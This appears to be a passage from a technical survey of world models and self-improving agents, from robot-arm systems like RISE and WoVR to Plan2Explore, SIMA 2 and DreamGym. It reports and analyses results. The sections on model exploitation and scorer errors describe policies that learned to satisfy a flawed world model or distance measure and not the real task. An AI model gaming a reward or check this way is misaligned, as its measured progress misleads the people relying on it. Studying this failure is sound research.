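The three systems with hardware results in the table below differ in whether they refit the world model. RISE describes its training as a self-improving loop, but its dynamics and value models are trained once and only the policy improves in the loop. WoVR refitted its model in simulated experiments but used a fixed one for its real robots. World-VLA-Loop refitted its model between two rounds on a real arm.

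| System | Real task | Imitation only | After imagined practice | World model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | Sort bricks on a moving belt | 35% | 85% | Fixed |
| RISE | Pack a backpack | 30% | 85% | Fixed |
| RISE | Close a box | 35% | 95% | Fixed |
| WoVR | Three tasks on a Franka arm, average | 51.1% | 80.0% | Fixed |
| WoVR | Three tasks on an AgileX Piper arm, average | 15.5% | 28.9% | Fixed |
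| World-VLA-Loop | Put a cup on a plate | 13.3% | 50.0% | One refit |
| World-VLA-Loop | Push a cube into a dustpan | 26.7% | 53.3% | One refit |

The highest scores come from a system that never refits its world model, but the robots, tasks and starting policies differ too much to rank the systems. RISE's gain over imitation overstates the effect of practice in the model, because its policy learned from recorded failures and human corrections as well. RECAP, which uses the same recordings without imagined practice, scored 50%, 40% and 60% on the three tasks. Compared with RECAP, practice in the model added 35, 45 and 35 percentage points.

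For WoVR's hardware tests, Jiang and colleagues skipped the refit to save robot time and instead tried to cover more behaviour in advance. On the Franka arm, they recorded attempts by six versions of the imitation policy, saved at different points in its training, so that the model would see several styles of behaviour and kinds of mistake. They used 120 recorded attempts for each task. WMPO, an earlier method that also practises in a video model, reached 64.5% on the Franka and 18.9% on the Piper, whose position readings are noisier.

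*WoVR+* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to several camera views and longer tasks. In a task with four stages, a policy that completes each stage half the time reaches the fourth in about 12% of rollouts, and by then the world model is predicting from a long series of its own predictions. WoVR+ starts a quarter of its rollouts at the beginning of each stage, using recorded states, and gives a separate reward for completing that stage. The real robot's success rate at packaging a phone rose from 30% to 75%.

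### Refreshing the model or keeping it fixed

WoVR's simulated experiments include the most useful comparison, because they separate the effect of newer data from the effect of more data. Jiang and colleagues fitted the world model to different recordings, then trained policies on two sets of tasks from LIBERO, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks.

| Recordings behind the world model | Average success |
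|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 50.0% |
| 1,500 from the original policy | 75.8% |
| 2,500 from the original policy | 77.5% |
| 1,500 from the original policy and 1,000 from the improved one | 82.5% |

Practice in the first, fixed model produced most of the gain. Another 1,000 recordings of the original policy added only 1.7 points, while 1,000 recordings of the improved policy added 6.7. Updating the model to reflect the improved policy therefore added 5 points more than the same amount of extra data from the original one. In the training curves, success inside the model kept rising before the refit while success in the real test environment lagged behind. The refit helped by narrowing this gap.

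World-VLA-Loop provides evidence from a physical robot. In the first round, the policy learned to move the gripper in front of the cube instead of pushing it properly, because the world model wrongly predicted the results of that movement. The team recorded attempts by this policy, added them to the data and retrained the world model. The next policy pushed the cube more precisely.

| Task | Imitation only | After round 1 | After round 2 |
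|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cup on a plate | 13.3% | 36.7% | 50.0% |
| Push a cube into a dustpan | 26.7% | 40.0% | 53.3% |

The policy started again from the imitation version in each round, so the second policy did not start with the first one's skill. The data carried over, and through it the model. This makes the second round a fairly good test of the refreshed model. But the model also had more data in the second round, and there was no comparison with an equal amount of older data, as in WoVR. The sample is also small, with 30 attempts behind each figure. Over both tasks, the second round raised the total from 23 successes in 60 to 31. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in seven. The first round's gain, from 12 to 23, is much less likely to be due to chance.

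Other experiments suggest that the need to refit the world model varies. Amigo and colleagues needed seven rounds of corrections before their humanoid could lift a real box reliably. In Lu and colleagues' tests on Pong, freezing the model clearly hurt three of the five agents but not the other two. RISE did well with a fixed model, possibly because its short rollouts stay close to recorded states.

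### How often to refit, and with which data

How long a refit takes depends on the model. In World-VLA-Loop, fitting the model to a task with 100 recordings takes about 4 hours on eight Nvidia H100 processors, while the policy practises for 25 to 35 hours. A refit between rounds therefore adds little computation, and running the robot and resetting the scene are the larger burden. RISE's dynamics model was pretrained for a week on sixteen H100s and then took about three days on eight to adapt to its tasks, so refitting it several times would be much harder to justify.

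Infrequent updates to the world model have another advantage on physical robots. Jiang and colleagues point out that the robot needs supervision only during the short periods of data collection, not while the policy trains inside the model. The disadvantage is that the policy may exploit an error in the model for a long time before new data exposes it.

The simplest way to use new recordings is to add them to the old ones and sample from all of them equally. In WoVR's refit, 1,000 of the 2,500 recordings (40%) were new. In a longer loop, the newest data would have less and less influence. If a robot adds 100 recordings in every round, the latest batch makes up half the data after the second round but a tenth after the tenth. Discarding the old data would avoid this, but the model could then forget situations that the improved policy rarely encounters, including failures the policy has learned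 to avoid.

Training the policy involves a similar choice. RISE mixes imagined experience with the demonstrations and other recordings from before practice began. Yang and colleagues varied the share of recorded data on the brick-sorting task:

| Share of recorded data | Picking and placing | Whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15.0% | 5% |
| 30% | 78.8% | 25% |
| 60% | 90.0% | 50% |
| 90% | 90.0% | 30% |

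The policy lost most of its ability to pick up and place bricks when it had too little recorded data, while too much kept it close to the recordings and gave it less chance to discover anything better. These test runs scored lower than the final system, so their scores are useful only for comparison with each other. The best share of recorded data may differ for another task, and Yang and colleagues regard the right balance as an open problem.

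In a second test on the same task, training on recorded data alone gave 35% success. Letting the policy try its own actions in the model, but only from recorded states, raised this to 40%. Letting rollouts also continue from states the model had predicted raised it to 70%. Most of the improvement therefore came from situations outside the recordings, where the model's predictions are harder to trust.

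### Agents that work with text and web pages

Language-model agents face the same problem when they browse websites or use software. Their world model is usually another language model, which predicts the next page or message after an action. This model can become outdated as the agent learns to reach pages it used to miss.

A web page can run to thousands of tokens, while a single click may change only a few items on it. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that some models therefore predict only the change. DynaWeb, a 2026 system, trains its model to describe in words what an action would change, then reconstructs the next page from that description, so the agent can practise on a series of reconstructed pages. Like RISE, it also mixes recorded expert behaviour into this practice. However, Li and colleagues report that in one earlier comparison, describing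 changes lost accuracy faster than the other formats as plans became longer.

WebEvolver, from 2025, trains the world model and the agent together on data the agent collects from real websites. During training, the world model stands in for the web and generates more examples. It also predicts the results of possible actions when the agent is working. WebEvolver reports a gain of about 10% over earlier self-improving web agents.

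*COMAP* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026) tested more directly what happens when the world model stops learning. COMAP looks only one step ahead. The agent drafts an action, the world model predicts the resulting text, and the agent keeps or revises the action. After the agent acts, the world model trains on the real outcome. While the world model is unreliable, COMAP often replaces its prediction with the real outcome during training, so that the agent does not learn from bad predictions. As the world model improves, COMAP gradually uses more of its predictions.

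The team scored the world model by how well it predicted what an action would change. If opening a drawer changes one fact and the model predicts that change plus one that does not happen, it scores about 67% (the F1 score, which combines missed changes and false ones). Averages over household tasks, science experiments, online shopping and software tools were:

| Training of the world model | 4-billion-parameter version | 8-billion-parameter version |
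|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 26.7% | 32.7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 44.9% | 57.3% |
| Training on the agent's own experience | 76.0% | 84.0% |
| Full COMAP method | 85.4% | 90.3% |

Most of the improvement over fine-tuning came with the agent's own experience. The full method adds a teacher, a slowly changing copy of the model that also sees the real outcome and uses it to produce more detailed training targets.

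When Liu and colleagues froze the world model after its initial training, its score on the household tasks fell by 26.9% for the smaller version and 29.1% for the larger one. They did not report task success for that test. But agents without any predictions completed fewer household tasks, by 9.8% and 24.1%, so worse predictions would probably reduce task success too.

COMAP raised the smaller agent's average overall success rate to 60.2%, compared with 51.5% for the best earlier method, which also uses a world model. For the larger agent, the figures were 72.1% and 69.5%. COMAP does not need a reward while the agent and the world model improve together, but its initial training depends on expert demonstrations. It also requires an environment that can return to an earlier state, so that the expert's action and the agent's can both run to the end. Live websites usually do not allow this.

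Refreshing the model also did not stop errors from growing over several steps. On the science tasks, the smaller model's score fell from 86.1% for predictions one step ahead to 32.4% for predictions ten steps ahead. The agent's success rate was 24.8% when it used ten-step predictions, compared with 51.6% when it used one-step predictions.

### When the gains level off

Over three rounds, the accuracy of COMAP's world model settled early, while the agent's success kept rising with small fluctuations. A steady prediction score is therefore not a reason to end the loop, since the agent may still be learning to use predictions that are already reliable.

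Earlier web agents that trained on their own successful attempts improved for a few rounds and then stopped. WebEvolver attributes this to limited exploration, since an agent that keeps visiting similar pages collects similar data. Refitting the world model cannot add much when the policy collects no new data to learn from.

World-VLA-Loop's gains on the cube task were 13.3 points in each of the two rounds. On the cup task, they fell from 23.4 points to 13.3. Two rounds and 30 attempts per measurement are too few to show whether progress was slowing. None of these experiments shows improvement speeding up from round to round.

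### Learning during a single episode

All the systems described so far update the model between episodes or alongside training. In *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Burchi, Dharejo and Timofte (2026) keep updating it while they test the finished agent. They mainly use Memory Maze, where the agent must repeatedly find objects of a given colour. Every episode has a new layout, so a model that has learned about mazes in general still has to remember the current one.

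Normally a Dreamer agent keeps such information in its recurrent state. Burchi and colleagues store it in the network's weights as well:

1. At the start of an episode, the agent copies its trained world model, policy and critic, and opens an empty replay buffer.
2. After each action, it trains all three again. Half of the data comes from the current episode and half from the original training.
3. The parts that encode and decode images stay fixed, because walls and objects look much the same in every maze. The parts that predict what comes next are free to change.
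4. When the episode ends, the agent discards the changes and goes back to its trained weights.

On the largest maze, the updates raised the score of R2I, the strongest agent in the study, from 42.0 to 54.1 points, compared with 67.7 for a human player. R2I is a version of Dreamer with a different kind of sequence model. The benefit grew as the agent saw more of each maze, and after 4,000 steps it was collecting rewards 53.7% faster than without the updates. DreamerV3, which had a quarter as much initial training as R2I, improved only from 6.0 to 7.9 points on the largest maze.

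Burchi and colleagues also built a simpler, two-dimensional maze and used it to test which data the updates need:

| Data for the updates | DreamerV3 | TWISTER | R2I |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 46.2 | 72.0 | 171.6 |
| Original training data only | 47.0 | 69.2 | 171.7 |
| Current episode only | 117.6 | 167.6 | 218.8 |
| Current episode only, after collecting 1,024 samples | 173.5 | 210.1 | 240.1 |
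| Half from each, from the start | 185.0 | 240.1 | 244.3 |

Using the same amount of computation to train on old data made almost no difference (second row), so extra training alone doesn't explain the improvement. New data helped all three agents, but early in an episode there is so little of it that the model can overfit. Waiting for more data reduces this risk but delays the benefit. Mixing old data with the new worked better still and let the agent start learning immediately.

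The method helped little on tasks where memory isn't the main difficulty, raising DreamerV3's average from 776 to 788 on 20 simulated control tasks and from 109.5% to 111.1% of the human score on 26 Atari games. The method is also slow, taking about 39 minutes for each episode in the largest maze, even with the image networks kept fixed. Updating them as well would take just over an hour and bring no improvement.

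Within an episode, the world model and the policy both improve, and each can help the other. But the agent returns to its trained weights after each episode, so it carries nothing it learned in one maze into the next. Burchi and colleagues plan to use the same updates while the agent explores during training, when better behaviour could also lead to more useful data.

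## Letting the agent choose its own experience and tasks

Refitting a world model helps only if the new recordings contain something the agent hasn't learned, and practice on a fixed task produces less and less of it. Suppose the robot arm practises one grasp, and each update compares eight attempts, as in GRPO. When the grasp works half the time, almost every group of eight contains both successes and failures. When it works 99% of the time, all eight attempts succeed in 92% of groups, so none is better than the average and the policy learns nothing from those groups. The same problem arises when the grasp works only 1% of the time, because all eight attempts fail in 92% of groups.

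*Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that change along with their surroundings, describes fixed tasks and fixed feedback as a limit on self-improvement. One response is to select tasks from an existing pool based on what the agent can currently do. This makes better use of the pool, but the agent may eventually master every task in it. The other is to generate new tasks. Either way, the agent needs a measure of what it has yet to learn and a score for each attempt.

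### Rewarding disagreement between predictors

*Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) introduces Plan2Explore, an agent that builds on the first Dreamer and explores without any task.

1. The agent records a few episodes of random actions and fits its world model to them.
2. It also trains five small networks on the same data. Each takes a latent state and an action and predicts the embedding of the next image, a list of 1,024 numbers. The five networks start from different random weights and see the data in a different order.
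3. The variance of their predictions becomes the reward.
4. A policy and a critic train on imagined rollouts to maximise this reward, just as they would for an ordinary task.
5. The agent runs the policy in the real environment, adds the recording to its data, and refits the world model and the five networks.

With $K$ networks, the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ is

$$D(s_t, a_t) = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\mu_k - \bar\mu)^2$$

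where $\mu_k$ is the prediction of network $k$ and $\bar\mu$ is the average prediction. For the robot arm, let the prediction be a single number, the block's position after a push. For a familiar push, the networks might predict 0.49, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51, which gives a reward of 0.00005. For a push at an angle the arm has never tried, they might predict 0.2, 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The reward is then 0.095, so the policy learns to try that push. Once the arm has tried it often enough, the predictions converge, the reward disappears, and the policy has to look elsewhere.

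MOPO, the offline method described earlier, subtracts a similar measure of uncertainty from the reward because it can't collect data about uncertain situations and has to avoid them. Plan2Explore can collect that data, so it seeks those situations out.

Imagined rollouts let the policy aim for situations several steps beyond anything in the recordings. Sekar and colleagues compared the full agent with a version that looked only one step ahead of recorded states. After exploration, the full agent learned to run as a simulated cheetah with a score of 784, while the one-step version scored 9.

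### Why disagreement copes better with noise

A simpler way to explore is to reward surprise, the difference between the model's prediction and what happened. This fails when part of the environment is random. Suppose a light beside the robot arm is on at random on half of the steps. A network trained on squared error will learn to predict 0.5, the average of on (1) and off (0). Its squared error will be 0.25 at every step, however much data it sees, so an agent rewarded for surprise can keep watching the light forever.

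All five of Plan2Explore's networks will also learn to predict 0.5. They are wrong every time, but they agree, so the reward falls to zero. In terms of information theory, disagreement approximates the expected information gain:

$$\text{information gain} = H(e) - H(e \mid w)$$

Here $e$ is the embedding of the next image, and both terms are conditioned on the current state and action. $H(e)$ is the total uncertainty about $e$. $H(e \mid w)$ is the uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew the best model parameters $w$, and it comes from noise in the environment. The difference $H(e) - H(e \mid w)$ is the uncertainty the agent can still remove by learning.

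The light will still attract the agent at first, until the networks have enough data to converge. The method can also miss errors that all five networks share, because their disagreement is then low and the agent has no incentive to collect the data that would correct them. Sekar and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots without adding a source of noise, so they have an argument for its advantage under noise but no direct experimental evidence.

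### Results after exploring without rewards

The agents explored for 3.5 million simulator steps on each of 20 control tasks, seeing only images. Sekar and colleagues then supplied the reward function for the task. The agent used it to label its recordings, trained a reward predictor, and trained a new policy in its world model with no further interaction. The comparison included the same agent with a surprise reward, one that explored at random, and an ordinary Dreamer that received the task's rewards throughout:

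| Task | Plan2Explore | Surprise | Random actions | Dreamer with rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum swing-up | 793 | 57 | 17 | 829 |
| Hopper hop | 433 | 390 | 12 | 337 |
| Finger turn, hard | 271 | 290 | 464 | 436 |
| Quadruped walk | 183 | 368 | 130 | 921 |
| Average of 20 tasks | 564 | 489 | 342 | 695 |

Plan2Explore reached 81% of Dreamer's average without knowing the task while it collected data. Its lead over surprise is less secure, because it won on only 12 of the 20 tasks and about half of its lead in the average comes from the pendulum task. With three training runs per task, the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

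In a second test on eight tasks, the agents explored for a million steps and then practised the task for 150,000 more. Plan2Explore averaged 644, compared with 700 for a Dreamer that had rewards for all 1.15 million steps.

Exploring without a task also produced a more general model. Sekar and colleagues used recordings of a Dreamer agent that had learned to make the cheetah run forward to train policies for running backward and for flipping in either direction. These policies did about as poorly as those trained with random exploration, while Plan2Explore did well on all of these tasks. This fits the Pong experiments by Lu and colleagues, in which world models were accurate mainly for behaviour close to that of the policies trained with them.

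### LEXA and goals from the agent's own recordings

Plan2Explore finds new situations, but a person still has to give it a reward function before it learns to do anything useful in them. *Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models* (Mendonca, Rybkin and colleagues, 2021) introduced LEXA (Latent Explorer Achiever), which also practises reaching goals it sets itself. LEXA trains two policies in one world model. The explorer seeks disagreement, as in Plan2Explore. The achiever receives a random image from the replay buffer and learns to recreate the scene in it. If the explorer once knocked a block into a corner of the table, an image of the block in that corner can become a goal. Each policy controls half of the real episodes.

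To train the achiever, LEXA needs a score for how close a state is to the goal. Mendonca and colleagues tried two. The first measures how similar the two latent states are (their cosine similarity). The second uses a network that estimates how many time steps it takes to get from one image to the other, which it learns from imagined rollouts. They then gave the finished agents goal images they had chosen themselves, 40 in all. The figures are success rates:

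| Environment | Similarity | Time steps | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen with movable objects | 6.0% | 37.5% | 0.2% |
| Robot arm with two blocks | 45.8% | 69.4% | 35.4% |
| Four-legged robot, body poses | 56.1% | 31.4% | 22.5% |
| Two-legged robot, body poses | 73.1% | 36.7% | 40.0% |

The similarity score worked better when the goal was a body pose. In scenes with objects, it gave too much weight to the arm's position, which is easy to match, so the policy copied the arm's pose and ignored the objects. The time-step score gives the arm little weight because the arm can move into place quickly. Neither score was best everywhere, and LEXA has no way to choose between them.

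When goals are random, the achiever also wastes practice on things it can already do. *Planning Goals for Exploration* (2023) instead chooses goals for the exploration they should make possible once the agent reaches them.

### SIMA 2 in worlds generated by Genie 3

LEXA's goals are images of things that have already happened, in an environment that people built. In late 2025, Google DeepMind tested a loop in which other AI models provide the tasks, the scores and even the environment. The agent, SIMA 2, is a version of the company's Gemini model that sees a game's screen and controls the mouse and keyboard. The SIMA Team (2025), in *SIMA 2*, describes the loop:

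1. One Gemini model, the task setter, looks at the current scene and proposes an instruction that the agent can probably carry out.
2. SIMA 2 attempts it.
3. Another Gemini model watches a video of the attempt and scores it from 0 to 100 using a written rubric. The score depends on whether the agent completed the task and whether it avoided unnecessary actions. A score of 50 or more counts as a success.
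4. SIMA 2 trains on the scored attempts, and the loop repeats.

The task setter can also receive the agent's test results and propose more tasks that exercise its weaker skills. Only SIMA 2 is retrained.

The team first tried the loop in *ASKA*, a Viking survival game that was not part of SIMA 2's training. They began with a fixed list of tasks, including gathering berries and putting out a campfire, so that they could study improvement separately from the choice of tasks. SIMA 2 initially succeeded at less than a quarter of the tasks and eventually at all of them. Its average score also rose above that of people who had played the game for several hours, but the rubric penalized unnecessary actions, so a higher score does not necessarily mean more completed tasks.

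With the task setter on, the agent learned to use *ASKA*'s crafting menu, which it had struggled to use before. People then directed it through the early game one instruction at a time. It got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour.

The other experiment took place in Genie 3, a world model that generates a scene from a text description or an image and updates it in real time as someone moves through it. (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi's *Genie 4* introduced its successor in October 2026.) SIMA 2 practised in photorealistic city scenes, mostly on navigation tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop. Its scores rose on nearly all of these tasks, often by 25 points or more. They also rose on most of the test tasks, set in natural landscapes where it had not practised.

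The paper mentions successive rounds of training but does not give their number, so readers cannot work out the gain per round or whether progress was slowing. In the Genie 3 experiment, the researchers divided the scenes and tasks into training and test sets beforehand. The results therefore show that an agent can improve inside generated worlds, but they are weaker evidence that it can choose its own tasks there. Genie 3 itself did not learn from SIMA 2's attempts.

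### DreamGym and tasks of the right difficulty

*Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes DreamGym, a system developed mainly at Meta that trains language-model agents for shopping sites, web browsing and household tasks described in text. Despite its name, DreamGym is not a version of Dreamer. Its world model, which the team calls an experience model, is a language model with 8 billion parameters.

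When the agent acts, the experience model receives the action, the history of the attempt, the task and a few similar examples from a replay buffer. It writes out its reasoning about what the action would do, then the next state and the reward. For a shopping site, the state is a short list of the items and buttons on the page instead of the page's full code. The reward is 1 if the attempt ends with the task completed and 0 otherwise. The buffer starts with recordings from real environments and grows as the system adds its own synthetic attempts.

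To choose tasks, DreamGym runs each one $n$ times and calculates the variance of the rewards $r^i$:

$$V_\tau = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r^i - \bar r)^2$$

A task's value is highest, at 0.25, when four of eight attempts succeed. It is about 0.11 when one succeeds, and 0 when all succeed or all fail. The experience model then writes harder variations of the high-value tasks. A fixed cap on the share of synthetic tasks ensures that training still includes the original ones.

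Removing the task generator lowered the success rate from 63.9% to 57.3% on the shopping benchmark and from 13.3% to 7.3% on the web benchmark. On the shopping benchmark, the agent without the generator still improved at first but levelled off sooner, which is direct evidence that a fixed set of tasks eventually stops helping the agent improve.

Chen and colleagues compared this training with GRPO in the real benchmark environments. These are average success rates for three language models:

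| Training | Real transitions | WebShop (shopping) | ALFWorld (household) | WebArena (web) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO in the real environment | 80,000 | 64.4% | 72.0% | 6.5% |
| GRPO in DreamGym | 0 | 63.8% | 66.5% | 11.7% |
| DreamGym, then the real environment | 5,000 | 72.5% | 74.4% | 11.6% |

The zero covers only transitions collected during the agent's reinforcement learning, and the experience model had already trained on recordings from these environments. Synthetic practice matched real practice on shopping, fell short on household tasks, and did better on web tasks in WebArena. Part of the difference on WebArena is because it is slow and hard to reset, which makes it a poor setting for real practice. The paper's text gives DreamGym's WebArena success rate as above 30%, but its results table lists rates between 9% and 15%.

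The last row may be the most useful result. Agents that practiced on synthetic experience and then on a small amount of real experience beat agents trained on 80,000 real transitions on all three benchmarks, although the margin was small on household tasks.

### What people still supplied

Google DeepMind's announcement *SIMA 2* (2025) states that the agent improves on tasks it previously failed, and that it does so "entirely independently of human-generated demonstrations and intervention". This is a reasonable description of the self-improvement loop, since nobody demonstrated the new tasks. A headline in Tech Times' *DeepMind World Models Train Robots in Imagined Worlds* (2026) shortened the claim to "without human data", which is wrong about the agent because most of its original training data consists of recordings of people playing games.

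Those recordings matter a great deal, because a loop like this has very little to learn from if the agent almost never succeeds. Before any training on games, the Gemini model that SIMA 2 is based on completed 3.2% of the automatically checked game tasks.

People supplied something to each of the four systems:

| System | Scoring | Starting data | Form of the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan2Explore | The disagreement formula, then a reward function for each task | A few episodes of random actions | Reward functions |
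| LEXA | A choice of two distance measures | None from people | Images of a goal |
| SIMA 2 | A Gemini model with a rubric adjusted to match people's preferences | Recorded human play, with written instructions | Short written instructions, guided by a prompt to the task setter |
| DreamGym | A success-or-failure reward, which the experience model learned to predict | Public recordings of agents at work, and a set of seed tasks | Written variations on the seed tasks |

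The two older systems needed much less starting data, but they worked in small simulators that people had built. The newer ones handle more varied tasks because they start from models trained on large amounts of human text, images and video. Even systems that never use the real environment need some starting data. Li and colleagues describe Simia, in which a language model simulates the user, the agent and the environment. Simia produced more than 90,000 synthetic transitions from a handful of seed recordings.

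All four loops change the data or tasks the agent practises on, which the standard Dreamer cycle leaves to the policy's behaviour, but none changes its rule for choosing them. Plan2Explore keeps disagreement as the reward however well it works, and DreamGym always prefers tasks with a success rate near 50%. Zong and colleagues likewise note that in loops of this kind generally, the agent and its environment both change, but people design the mechanism that changes them.

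### When the scorer is wrong

In LEXA's kitchen experiments, scoring the policy with a less suitable distance measure cut success from 37.5% to 6.0%, even though the world model and explorer were the same. The policy had learned to do what the measure rewarded, which did not reliably match the task. This is a form of the same problem as model exploitation.

A scorer that is usually right can still mislead the agent, especially on hard tasks. Suppose a loop trains only on attempts that the scorer accepts, and that the scorer accepts 90% of real successes and 10% of failures:

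| Real success rate on the task | 50% | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted attempts that really succeeded | 90% | 50% | 8% |

The scorer is equally accurate in all three cases, but on the hardest task most of the attempts it accepts are failures. A loop that keeps moving to harder tasks therefore needs an increasingly accurate scorer.

Random scoring errors can also distort the choice of tasks. If the robot arm attempts an impossible grasp and the scorer passes half of the attempts by mistake, the rewards have a variance of 0.25. DreamGym would rate this task as ideal by its formula and generate more like it. This is the same problem as the flashing light, because reward variance does not distinguish noise from what the agent can learn.

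These errors can go unnoticed if the same scorer measures progress. The SIMA Team used its Gemini scorer both to train the agent and to measure the gains in Genie 3, so an attempt it scored too highly would have counted as improvement. The shelter in *ASKA* is better evidence because the game's rules determine whether it exists. The team had five people judge each video for some of its other results, and people could judge a sample of the Genie 3 attempts in the same way. DreamGym's scores are more reliable in this respect because they come from the real benchmarks rather than the experience model.

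A loop can also update the scorer. Zong and colleagues describe PEBBLE, in which a reward model learns from comparisons between pairs of attempts. Whenever the reward model changes, PEBBLE rescores the attempts already in the replay buffer, so the agent does not keep training on old scoring errors. But the method needs a reliable way to determine which attempt was better, and in the work Zong and colleagues survey, a program written by people does this.

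## Changing the learning procedure itself

Plan2Explore, LEXA, SIMA 2 and DreamGym change what an agent practises on, but the rules that turn practice into a better policy stay as people wrote them. For a DreamerV3 run, people set these rules in advance:

| Part of the learning procedure | What stays fixed |
|---|---|
| World model's losses | The prediction, dynamics and representation losses, with weights of 1, 1 and 0.1 |
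| Actor and critic updates | The λ-return, the discount factor, and the weight of the entropy bonus |
| Architecture | The recurrent model, the 32 categorical variables, and the size of every layer |
| Schedule | Learning rates, 15-step rollouts, batch size and replay ratio |

Training changes the networks' weights, along with a few running statistics such as the range of returns. Each task gets a new agent, so a robot arm that has learned to lift nine objects will need about as many attempts to learn to lift a tenth, equally difficult one as it needed for the first.

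Researchers have tried three ways to make the learning procedure itself improve: training a network to learn within its own memory, replacing the update rule with a second network, and having a program rewrite its code.

### Learning inside the network's memory

A recurrent network updates its memory at every step, even when its weights are fixed. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) used this to turn the search for a learning procedure into an ordinary reinforcement learning problem.

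Suppose the block is in one of five closed drawers and stays there for several attempts before someone moves it. A good agent would search the drawers on the first attempt and go straight to the right one afterwards. RL² trains an agent to do this as follows:

1. Draw a task at random, which here means choosing a drawer. The agent gets a fixed number of episodes at this task, and together they form a trial.
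2. At every step, give the network its last action, the reward that followed, and a flag for the end of an episode, as well as the usual observation. It needs them to work out what succeeded.
3. Keep the network's memory from one episode to the next, and clear it only when a new trial begins.
4. Adjust the weights with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm so that the total reward over the whole trial goes up.

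Step 4 is slow and takes many trials. Afterward, the weights stay fixed, and the agent learns each new task quickly by changing only its memory. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that such an agent explores without being told to. Because the objective covers several episodes, the agent gets more reward if it finds out early which task it faces.

Duan and colleagues first tested RL² on bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses among several arms and each arm pays 1 with its own unknown probability. People have designed very good strategies for these problems. The Gittins index, for example, is optimal when there is no time limit and later rewards count for less. These are average total rewards:

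| Problem | Random choice | Gittins index | UCB1 | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 arms, 10 pulls | 5.0 | 6.6 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 10 arms, 100 pulls | 49.9 | 82.8 | 82.4 | 83.5 |
| 50 arms, 500 pulls | 249.6 | 463.7 | 457.6 | 438.9 |

RL² matched the human-designed algorithms on the short problems but fell behind on the longest. To find out why, Duan and colleagues trained the same network to imitate the Gittins index strategy, and it then performed as well as that strategy. So the network could represent a better learning procedure than the one it had learned, and the bottleneck was the slow algorithm that trained it.

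The results were similar on small random environments with ten states and five actions. With 10 episodes per environment, RL² collected 156.2 points, compared with 150.2 for the best human-designed method. With 100 episodes, it collected 1,914, compared with 1,974.

RL² learns its fast learning procedure, but people wrote the slow procedure that trains it, and that slow procedure never changes. The fast procedure is also suited only to tasks like those in training. If an agent has learned how to search five drawers, we have no reason to expect that it can learn to juggle.

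### MAMBA and rollouts that carry history

Dreamer already has a recurrent state that could store what an agent finds out about its current task. But DreamerV3 trains on recorded sequences of 64 steps that start at random points. If a robot arm found the right drawer at step 20 and the training sequence starts at step 200, the model has no record of the discovery.

Rimon, Jurgenson and colleagues (2024), in *MAMBA*, made three changes to DreamerV3:

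- The observation now includes the last reward and the current time step, which helps the model identify the task and predict when an episode will restart.
- The recurrent model processes the whole series of episodes from its first step. Training then uses a random selection of the resulting states, so the number of states per update stays the same.
- Early in training, the model processes only the beginning of each series, because an untrained model is inaccurate over long stretches. The length then grows steadily.

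Imagined rollouts therefore start from states that can contain information from earlier episodes, and the policy can practise using it.

The test tasks hide one or more goals that stay in place for several episodes. In Point Robot Navigation and Escape Room, the agent searches a half-circle for a goal or a door. In Rooms, it must find one goal per room, in order, and in Reacher, a two-jointed arm must touch hidden targets in order. VariBAD is a specialised meta-learning agent that trains without imagined rollouts. The DreamerV3 column shows an agent with the same settings as MAMBA but without the three changes:

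| Task | VariBAD | DreamerV3 | MAMBA | Real steps, VariBAD | Real steps, DreamerV3 and MAMBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Robot Navigation | 218.0 | 239.7 | 242.2 | 10 million | 2 million |
| Escape Room | 70.7 | 73.2 | 73.9 | 20 million | 4 million |
| Rooms, 3 goals | 158.7 | 142.6 | 156.2 | 100 million | 6 million |
| Rooms, 6 goals | −11.0 | 71.0 | 94.5 | 100 million | 6 million |
| Reacher, 1 goal | 473.7 | 503.4 | 655.5 | 150 million | 10 million |
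| Reacher, 4 goals | 0.0 | 0.1 | 77.7 | 150 million | 10 million |

Rimon and colleagues report that MAMBA needs up to 15 times less real experience than earlier meta-learning agents. This saving comes from Dreamer's original design, since DreamerV3 needed no more steps than MAMBA. The three changes instead improved the final return. On Reacher with one goal, MAMBA and the original DreamerV3 did about equally well in the first episode, and MAMBA did better in the second and third, when there were earlier episodes to remember. The result for four goals is less certain because it varied widely between the four training runs.

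Rimon and colleagues also explain why Dreamer copes better than VariBAD when a task has many parts. VariBAD learns to predict an entire series of episodes from every state, including rooms it has not reached, whereas Dreamer predicts one step ahead. They prove a bound on how far an agent falls short of the best possible return after training on $N$ sampled tasks, if each task splits into $K$ independent parts with $D$ unknown quantities each:

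$$\text{shortfall} \le K \cdot O\!\left(\left(\frac{\log N}{N}\right)^{\frac{\alpha}{2\alpha + D}}\right)$$

The constant $\alpha$ depends on how smoothly the tasks vary. Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and there are four rooms, each with one unknown goal position. Ignoring the logarithm, halving the bound takes 8 times as many training tasks if the agent treats the rooms separately ($D=1$), but 64 times as many if it treats them as one problem with four unknowns ($D=4$). In support of this reasoning, Rimon and colleagues found that VariBAD did better on four and five rooms when they limited its predictions to ten steps around the present.

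MAMBA also worked from images, scoring 215.6 on Reacher with a camera view, compared with 62.7 for DreamerV3. Its main drawback is that it is slow, because the recurrent model must process every step of a sequence in order.

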